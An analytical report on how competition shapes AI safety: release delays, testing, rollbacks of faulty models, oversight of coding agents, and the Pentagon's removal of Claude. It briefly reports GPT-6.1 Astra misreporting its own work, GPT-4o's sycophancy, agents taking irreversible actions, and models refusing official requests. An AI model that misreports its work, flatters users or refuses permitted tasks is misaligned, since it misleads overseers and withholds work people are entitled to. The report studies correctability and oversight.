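On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act in line with human intentions). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. He called six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

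Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market 11 days earlier. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, it had told investors about a delay of more than a month and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The commentator Tech Trenches treats the November announcement as publicity for a decision investors already knew about. He also objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check when training begins. But he accepts that Anthropic probably rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

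Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A major stock index was due to add the company at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise can't show how investors felt about the delay.

The safety benefit may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. A company that stops one training run can continue other research, and its rivals don't have to stop at all, so delaying one model doesn't necessarily delay the whole field as much. Likewise, in Gan's model, a single lab that slows down achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for every lab would.

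The delay might also have benefits that the estimate does not measure. Six weeks of security work could make the finished model harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early as before. The estimate illustrates why companies find it difficult to slow down alone, because Anthropic delays its own model by weeks to delay dangerous capabilities by only days.

### What made the companies hold back

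The events of 2026 might show that companies can resist competitive pressure, or that they do so only after an incident and while the public is watching. The August pause fits the second explanation well, since it was OpenAI's first pause in development for safety and came within weeks of a serious breach. Both companies also made their later decisions when AI safety was getting unusual attention, including a public argument over whether the whole industry should slow down.

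Some earlier decisions show that an incident is not always necessary for restraint. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that in 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. OpenAI set no new date, although the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released a strong open model. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by doing so.

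The companies' commercial positions may explain some of these decisions. Anthropic held Mythos back when it believed it was months ahead. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 when its predecessor was 25 days old, and Anthropic announced its training delay three weeks after releasing two new models. In all three cases, the company could slow down without leaving customers with an obviously outdated product. The August pause is only a partial exception because, although Astra was OpenAI's next major release, the company released it soon afterwards.

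Competition for staff can also encourage restraint. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Amodei argues that Anthropic can use this competition to raise standards. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that recruits may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what recruits value.

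Investors put pressure on AI companies to move faster. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI companies and their suppliers will spend more than $7 trillion on expansion over five years, a figure Mills (2026) cites in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. Mills argues that the leading developers must outpace competitors to earn a profit on that investment, and must also keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. In July 2026, many of the companies' employees signed a public letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which described intense competitive pressure on any company that might slow down alone.

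The evidence so far shows only that companies sometimes give up speed for safety, and that they don't always need a public incident to make them do it. Most of the known cases come from two leading companies. Delays usually become public because the company announces them or a journalist finds out, and the public is much less likely to learn about delays that managers considered and rejected. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a company that had fallen behind, and had suffered no recent incident, still held back a product it needed to catch up.

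### Why thinner testing makes correction harder

Less testing before release leaves more faults for users to find, and more people may depend on the product by then. For example, if a new model has ten serious faults and each week of testing finds a fifth of those that remain, one week of testing leaves eight undiscovered, while four weeks leave about four.

| Weeks of testing | Serious faults left at release |
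|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.3 |

Testing finds the most faults in its first few weeks. In this example, cutting the tests from 16 weeks to 8 lets through between one and two extra faults, while cutting them from 8 weeks to 1 lets through about six. The cut from months to days reported by the Financial Times could therefore let through many more faults than a moderate cut to a long testing period.

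Suppose that 100 businesses build the model into their work at launch and that their number doubles every month. Repairing a fault before launch disrupts none of them. If users discover the same fault three months after launch, repairing it could disrupt 800 businesses, some of which may have designed their own software around the fault. The repair might take the developer equally long in both cases, but correcting the fault after launch takes more work in total because customers have to check and change their own systems.

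Longer testing helps much less with faults that appear only in real use. OpenAI found such faults when its staff used a new model for long tasks, and it paused their access to the model. After a public launch, the same pause would have interrupted customers' work. A company under pressure to release could therefore lose more by skipping limited internal use than by shortening automated tests.

Some faults also make other faults harder to find. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own work, so a user who relied on its account might not have noticed that it had deleted a file or skipped a check. Colleagues could then have built on the result without knowing about the mistake. OpenAI's testers prevented this by finding the tendency before release.

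Testing before release matters most for open-weight models. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in 2025, Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

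## How speed and low friction affect correction after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it after release, sometimes within hours. The table compares six changes that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI made to systems already in use. The times come from company statements or simple calculations based on them. Two rows cover OpenAI's removal of its model GPT-4o. This was a product decision, not a repair, but it shows how users can obstruct a withdrawal.

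| Change | Time to detect | Time to correct | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update rolled back, April 2025 | 2 to 3 days | Hours for a partial fix, about 2 days for the full rollback | Users also lost the update's improvements | All GPT-4o use in ChatGPT |
| o4-mini update rolled back, June 2025 | Under a week for detection and decision together | Not published | Users lost a change to the length of answers | The new version of o4-mini |
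| Grok disabled on X, July 2025 | About 7 to 13 hours | About 3 to 9 hours | The chatbot went offline | Grok's account on X |
| GPT-4o withdrawn, August 2025 | No fault | Reversed for subscribers after a day | Users lost a model they relied on, without notice | Consumer ChatGPT, but not large organisations or outside software |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | No fault | 15 days after the announcement | 0.1% of users still chose it each day | ChatGPT, but not outside software |
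| GPT-5.2 setting restored, February 2026 | Up to 25 days | 25 days including detection | Users got less reasoning than they had selected | Everyone who used the setting |

### A fault that users liked

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

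That is a fast correction for a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. But the fault had also reached everyone in a day or two, through the same system that let OpenAI repair the model for everyone in a day.

Some expert testers had also warned OpenAI before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated tests, which looked good, and to a small group of users who had tried the update and liked it, so it went ahead with the release. The two to three days in the table count from release, not from this earlier warning.

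The numbers were misleading because they measured what users liked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

This is a problem for two of the economic arguments. In Tsoy's model, competition makes products safer because customers punish faults, but the customers in OpenAI's trial rewarded one. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a small group of users can reveal a danger, but OpenAI's small group did not reveal the fault because nobody was measuring it. OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals, so it is not evidence that competition hurried the update. Still, any company that competes for users has a reason to train its models on what pleases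 them.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. Automated monitoring, rather than user complaints, prompted its next rollback. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 the company reversed an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because the monitoring had detected more flagged content.

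### Fast repairs that do not last

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a change to the code that fed Grok instructions accidentally restored a set of old ones at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed bad responses the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update went live. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to notice the problem and another 3 to 9 to disable the chatbot.

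xAI then deleted the old instructions, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. But it had also promised a lasting repair less than two months earlier. After an update on 14 May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification". The company said it would make sure that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. A *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked which checks xAI had actually introduced.

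The two faults had different causes, and a review of prompts might not have caught the July change, which was in the surrounding code. Still, a company that quickly switches off its chatbot after each fault can score well on time to correct, even if users keep running into new versions of the same problem. A fair measure of correctability therefore also has to count how often similar faults return.

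In 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to correct a much less conspicuous fault. On 10 January, it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally did the same to Extended, the setting for people who wanted more careful reasoning, and restored that setting on 4 February.

Changing a setting on the company's own servers is about as easy as a correction can be, so most of the 25 days probably passed before anyone at OpenAI recognised the mistake. Antisemitic posts attract attention within hours, but a model that thinks for less time still gives plausible answers, and a user who gets a worse one may blame the way they asked the question. Fast repair helps little with faults like this unless the developer routinely checks that each setting still does what users were promised.

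### When users want the old model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, so that users would no longer have to choose between them, though many had preferred to choose. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in an online discussion with OpenAI's staff. The day after the release, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025).

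A week after the launch, OpenAI restored GPT-4o by default for all paying ChatGPT users, but not for those with free accounts. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reported that business and education customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans had 60 days before losing the old models.

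OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after its first attempt. In announcing the retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that subscribers had said they needed time to move their work to another model and liked GPT-4o's warmth. The company made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and waited until only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Out of 500 million users, that would be half a million people.

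The April and August withdrawals differed in their effect on users, not in technical difficulty, since OpenAI controlled the servers both times. The April rollback returned users to a model they already knew, while the August withdrawal took away a model that some people had built habits around, and they objected. Central hosting therefore makes withdrawal technically easy, but a company that depends on subscriptions may still be unwilling to go through with it.

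If GPT-4o had been dangerous, OpenAI might have ignored the complaints, but it had much less reason to resist them when it only wanted to simplify a menu. Some faults, though, are hard to separate from what users enjoy. People liked GPT-4o for its warmth, and its fault in April had been that it was too eager to please. A company that wanted to remove a model for encouraging unhealthy dependence would face the strongest objections from the most dependent users.

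Competition can give those objections more weight, because unhappy subscribers can leave. It can also help users by pushing a company to give proper notice. By May 2026, OpenAI was announcing retirements 30 or 90 days ahead. Long notice slows planned removals, but it doesn't have to delay an emergency rollback.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

The developer of a hosted model can move every user to a different version at their next message, without anyone installing anything. Copies of an open-weight model run on their users' own machines, so the developer can only publish a repaired version and ask people to switch. Users who have trained the model further on their own data would also have to repeat that training on the repaired version.

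Suppose hosting companies account for 60% of an open-weight model's use and install a repair within a week, while half of the remaining use switches to the repaired version within a year. The repair then covers 80% of use after a year. The other 20% may come from the users it is most important to reach, because someone who uses the model for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

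Automatic updates are a problem for people who want a model to stay the same. ChatGPT's users get repairs automatically, along with changes they did not want. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with newer models. OpenAI has also released models that users can download. It released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before it withdrew GPT-4o. Anyone who downloaded one can keep it unchanged for as long as they have a machine that can run it, but must find and install repairs themselves.

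OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, falls between these arrangements. In 2025 it offered both a version of GPT-4o that always pointed to the newest release and dated versions that stayed the same. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the models retired from ChatGPT in February 2026 remain available through the API. This continued access benefits businesses that have tested their software with one version.

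It also means that removing a model from ChatGPT leaves it running in other products. OpenAI could switch off the API version too, but every business that relied on it would have to adapt its software first or lose the service. The Pentagon faced the same difficulty on a larger scale when it set out to remove Claude. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar concession inside ChatGPT, temporary access to older models for organisations whose workflows depend on them.

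### Agents that act without approval

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. If an agent has to ask permission before each action, a person can stop a mistake before it needs correcting. This friction also slows the work, so users have a reason to remove it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

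Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it, because experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching dangerous actions. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

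Agents become harder to watch as they work for longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45. Across agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether people were involved and found that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

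Most mistakes by these agents could still be undone. In a sample of about a million actions, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test work before using it and restore an earlier version. The irreversible share may rise as agents take on more work in areas such as finance and medicine.

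Asking users for approval also provides less oversight than it appears to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected 39% of plans. People seem to stop reading repeated requests but still examine a proposal that gives them a real choice.

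Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task in which one routine request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's separate AI system that screens each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused just 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have blocked only 943. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, and people who did might have been more careful.

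In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It advertised that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, also offers an automatic review mode. Customers want agents that interrupt them less, and both companies have a commercial reason to provide them.

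In this case, removing friction may have made serious mistakes less common, because a better check replaced one that people had largely stopped using. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe, but he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Replacing people with one automatic check also means that a single weakness could let the same dangerous command through in every project until Anthropic fixes it, whereas a tired programmer who overlooks a command does so in one project.

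### What agent developers disclose

Anthropic's figures cover only its own customers, and the company publishes unusually detailed information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. It did not test the agents.

Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had none, although they could act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If one of a company's 50 agents were sending customers wrong invoices, the company would have to let it continue or halt the other 49 as well. That disruption gives managers a reason to postpone the correction.

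A customer who cannot find a stop control during an emergency gains little from it, even if an undocumented one exists. A documented control may still work poorly. Problems can also be hard to notice. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents either provided no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit.

Outsiders had even less information. The Index has eight safety entries for each agent, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240. Developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had a safety report that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Developers were more willing to publish evidence of ability, such as programming test scores, which helps sell a product. Competition may explain that pattern, but the Index does not compare developers under more pressure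 with those under less.

Almost all the agents depended on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can therefore fix a fault in many agents at once by changing a model, but a bad update would spread just as widely.

### Teams that release often

The best argument that speed helps correction comes from research on ordinary software. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. Gene Kim, who worked on its early studies, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that companies used to release software as rarely as once a year because each release caused so much disruption. The 2013 research suggested that reliability required much smaller and far more frequent releases.

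Releasing small changes often should make failures easier to correct. If a service fails after a release with one change, the team knows where to look, whereas finding the cause among a thousand changes may take days. A team that releases every day also has a well-practised way of delivering a repair.

DORA now counts the time a team needs to recover from a failed release as a measure of speed, which it calls throughput, along with how often the team releases and how long a finished change takes to reach users. It measures instability separately, by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. A team can therefore recover quickly and still be unstable because so many of its releases fail.

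AI seems to push teams toward faster but less stable software delivery. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput and higher instability. RedMonk (2025), a software analyst firm, noted that the link with instability had persisted from the previous year, when greater AI use was associated with lower throughput. Google Cloud (2025) explains that making more changes leads to instability when teams lack strong automated tests, good records of earlier versions and fast feedback.

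These survey answers cannot prove that AI caused the instability, but Google sells AI programming tools, so it had no commercial reason to find a link between AI and instability. The throughput result combines recovery time with release frequency, so it doesn't by itself show that teams using AI recover faster.

Data from CircleCI, a company whose software tests and assembles code changes, suggest that many do not. CircleCI (2026) analysed 28 million automated runs from September 2025 and found 59% more activity than a year before. Success rates on the main version of the code fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years, and average recovery time rose to 72 minutes, according to Thoughtworks, the consultancy that sponsored the report. These figures mostly describe failures that teams caught before users saw them, and CircleCI profits when companies worry about testing. CircleCI also reports that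 the most productive teams were shortening their recovery times.

DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI investment again identifies testing and approval as bottlenecks once programmers produce code faster, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (*「生成AIは失敗だった？」* ["Was generative AI a failure?"], 2026). Programmers also need extra time to review AI-written code.

This research concerns software that people write with AI, but it also applies to AI products. The faults in Grok and in GPT-5.2's settings both came from the code and configuration around a model. The research applies less well to GPT-4o's sycophancy, because monitoring software raises an alarm within seconds when a website crashes but raises none when a chatbot becomes too agreeable.

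### Faster repair and faster spread

The total time a service is broken depends on how many changes a team releases, how many fail and how long each repair takes. If a team releases 100 changes a month, 5% fail and each repair takes an hour, the service is broken for 5 hours a month. If AI doubles the number of changes and the failure rate rises to 7%, the total rises to 14 hours. To get back to 5 hours, the team would have to cut the average repair to about 21 minutes.

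InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity after AI more than doubled the number of code changes it accepted each month. Writing code faster is safe only if a company also speeds up finding and reversing mistakes by at least as much.

Small, frequent releases, automatic monitoring and a rollback that staff have practised all shorten the time to detect or correct a fault without exposing more people to it. Sending an update to everyone at once exposes more people to any fault it contains. If OpenAI had given the April update to 1% of ChatGPT's users for a week, a fault that took three days to notice would have reached about 5 million people instead of up to 500 million. Noticing the fault would have required someone to look for sycophancy among the 1%, since the company's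 actual trial had found only that people liked the model.

Rapid adoption can also make a system harder to remove, as in Collingridge's dilemma. OpenAI could replace a new version of GPT-4o after four days with little protest, but could not remove the model after 15 months. With agents, the danger is an irreversible action, such as sending an email, that happens before a person can intervene and that a later rollback cannot undo.

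Competition rewards fast repair as well as early release. But customers can see launch dates and new features much more easily than they can tell whether a supplier has practised rolling back a release. The missing entries in the Agent Index suggest that they often cannot find this out.

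## Removing an integrated model: Claude at the Pentagon

OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day because it ran ChatGPT on its own servers. The US Department of Defense had a harder job in 2026, when it set out to remove Anthropic's model Claude from military systems that staff and contractors had built around it. The department's leaders allowed six months, and the department announced after seven to eight months that it had finished. Contractors had predicted at the start how long the removal would take, so we can compare their predictions with what officials later reported.

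### One model on the classified networks

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security reviews for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the department's work.

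Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said its leaders recognised how dependent they were on Claude only after the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026. Anthropic had asked Palantir, the software company that hosts Claude on military networks, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael worried that the software might fail or refuse a task during the next operation. He described the leadership's reaction as a "whoa moment" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

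The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from supplying sensitive military systems. A memorandum of 5 March told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

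Some civilian agencies acted on the President's order much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall. These agencies and the Pentagon were all dropping the same supplier on the President's orders, so the difference suggests that deeper integration makes removal slower. But the President had given the Pentagon six months, and blocking a tool is easier than replacing the work it does.

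### What had to change besides the model

In March 2026 Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a story carried by Air Force Times. One of the biggest jobs was removing Claude from Maven, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons. Developers had used Claude Code to build some of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). One source said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

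The new systems also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. He also expected a substantial cost and lost productivity, though he gave no figure.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Developers did not want to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Other staff complied because they feared for their careers.

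People in some offices went back to searching data by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This took more effort, but they could still work without Claude, unlike the ambulance service that had let its dispatchers go. An organisation that had lost the people or skills to do the work manually would have had to keep the model running until a replacement was ready.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine said it took minutes. But staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

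Suppose an office has 50 workflows built on one model. Installing another model takes an hour, but each workflow takes one team three weeks to rebuild and test. With five teams, the switch takes 30 weeks. If the office had already tested every workflow with a second model, and each needed only two more days of work, the same teams would finish in four weeks. The time depends almost entirely on how much of this work the office did before it needed to switch.

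Removing a model can also introduce new mistakes. Kahn explained that people learn by trial and error where a model is weak and which of its answers need a second look. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. She expected the risk of people trusting the machine too much to be slightly higher at first. Staff with the most customised workflows would be the most exposed.

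Kahn also described Claude's role on classified networks as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software and could not launch a weapon. Reuters' sources described deeper dependence on Claude, especially among developers who had built agents and workflows. Even so, Claude was probably easier to remove than a model that directly operated equipment would have been.

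### When the use ended

On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

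In June, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September he said that the move was about 90% complete, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk wrote that this came eight months after the designation, which would be early November. But it also wrote that Anthropic could still request a rehearing in one of its court cases, and Anthropic did so on 13 October, so the statement probably came a little earlier.

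| Date in 2026 | Days since the President's order | What officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 18 | More than a month before the move could begin in Iran operations |
| June | 94 to 123 | About two-thirds complete |
| 10 September | 195 | About 90% complete, including all of Maven |
| After 25 September | More than 210 | Use had ceased |

A tenth of the work was still left on 10 September, so the department missed its 180-day deadline, probably by several weeks. It is unclear whether it met the later deadline of 29 September reported by MeriTalk. Either way, it was much faster than Saunders's estimate, which implied that the work would finish between March and September 2027. Saunders may have been thinking of a completely new system, while the department could often put a new model into software it had already approved. The department may also have sped up its reviews because its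 leaders badly wanted the change.

The percentages are rough. Michael did not explain whether he was counting users, contracts or pieces of software, and he had a reason to present the move as a success. If the June estimate dates from the middle of that month, the department moved about 19% of the work per month at first and about 8% per month over the summer. That slowdown would make sense if the department moved the easy systems first, but the two estimates may not measure the same thing.

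It is also unclear whether every use had stopped. On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it was not using Claude for "sort of war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things Anthropic refused to allow, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the spokesperson's statement and does not rule out other uses. For example, the department may have been using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. According to news reports cited in the district court's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos around April.

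Operational use therefore probably ended around the end of September 2026 or in the following weeks, seven to eight months after the order. The department removed Claude from Maven earlier, if Michael was right. Both dates rest on the department's account, which outsiders cannot check because they cannot inspect classified networks.

### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for the company under one of those laws. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet that law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

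On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority considered it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might fail during a military operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It concluded that the department had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that this conclusion conflicts with Lin's finding of retaliation.

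The two courts also applied different legal tests. According to the law firm Steptoe in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court held that the law in its case did not require a bad motive, but did not dispute that the law in Lin's case did. The dissenting judge thought both laws required one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

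Neither ruling forced the department to keep Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its own supplier, and most of the work had already moved by the time she ruled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, partly because it did not want judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war. The removal could therefore continue throughout the litigation.

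### A war, a lawsuit and a model that worked

The war with Iran makes seven to eight months an unreliable measure of how long it takes to remove an integrated model. The war began within days of the order, and the military kept using Claude to help identify possible targets. Commanders had good reason not to change a working tool in the middle of a campaign. But the war could also have sped up the search for a replacement, because the department's leaders feared that Claude might refuse a task when troops depended on it.

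Hopes of a settlement probably slowed Claude's removal, since managers who expect a decision to be reversed have little reason to spend money carrying it out. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close here". Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. In September, Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, still described the administration as not entirely aligned on Anthropic.

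Anthropic, however, does not seem to have obstructed the removal itself. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. A company that withheld technical help or customers' data could have made the move much slower.

The government removed Claude because of a dispute over limits on its use, which is the most important difference from an ordinary correction. Staff were not trying to get away from a faulty model, and many preferred Claude to the alternatives. If Claude had started misidentifying targets, commanders could have stopped using it the same day and worked more slowly until they had a substitute. The Pentagon's timeline shows how long an orderly replacement took, but it gives little evidence of how quickly the military could have stopped in an emergency or how much that would have disrupted its work.

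A less obvious fault might have lasted longer. If Claude had sometimes left relevant reports out of its summaries, staff who liked the model could have argued that it was still better than searching by hand, and delayed its removal for the same reasons they gave Reuters. Meanwhile, officers would have made decisions with incomplete information.

Fixing a fault in a model on these networks would also take longer than fixing one in ChatGPT. The model Anthropic supplied for national security work could not change once the department had installed it, and the company could not view, alter or shut down the installed copy. To correct the model itself, Anthropic would have had to train a new version, which cloud providers and the department would then have tested before approving. This arrangement protects the military from an unwanted update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but it also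 delays corrections.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had an easier problem in 2025. Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work, and nobody had to remove it. Lin's order describes the company's response as prompt but doesn't say exactly how long it took. For many faults, fast repair by the supplier matters more than the customer's ability to leave quickly.

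### What competition did

Competition helped create the dependence. Michael said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" because it pursued large customers more aggressively than its rivals, sending its own engineers to work alongside the customer's staff. This is a normal way to win business and probably made Claude more useful, but it also made more of the department's work rely on a single company's model.

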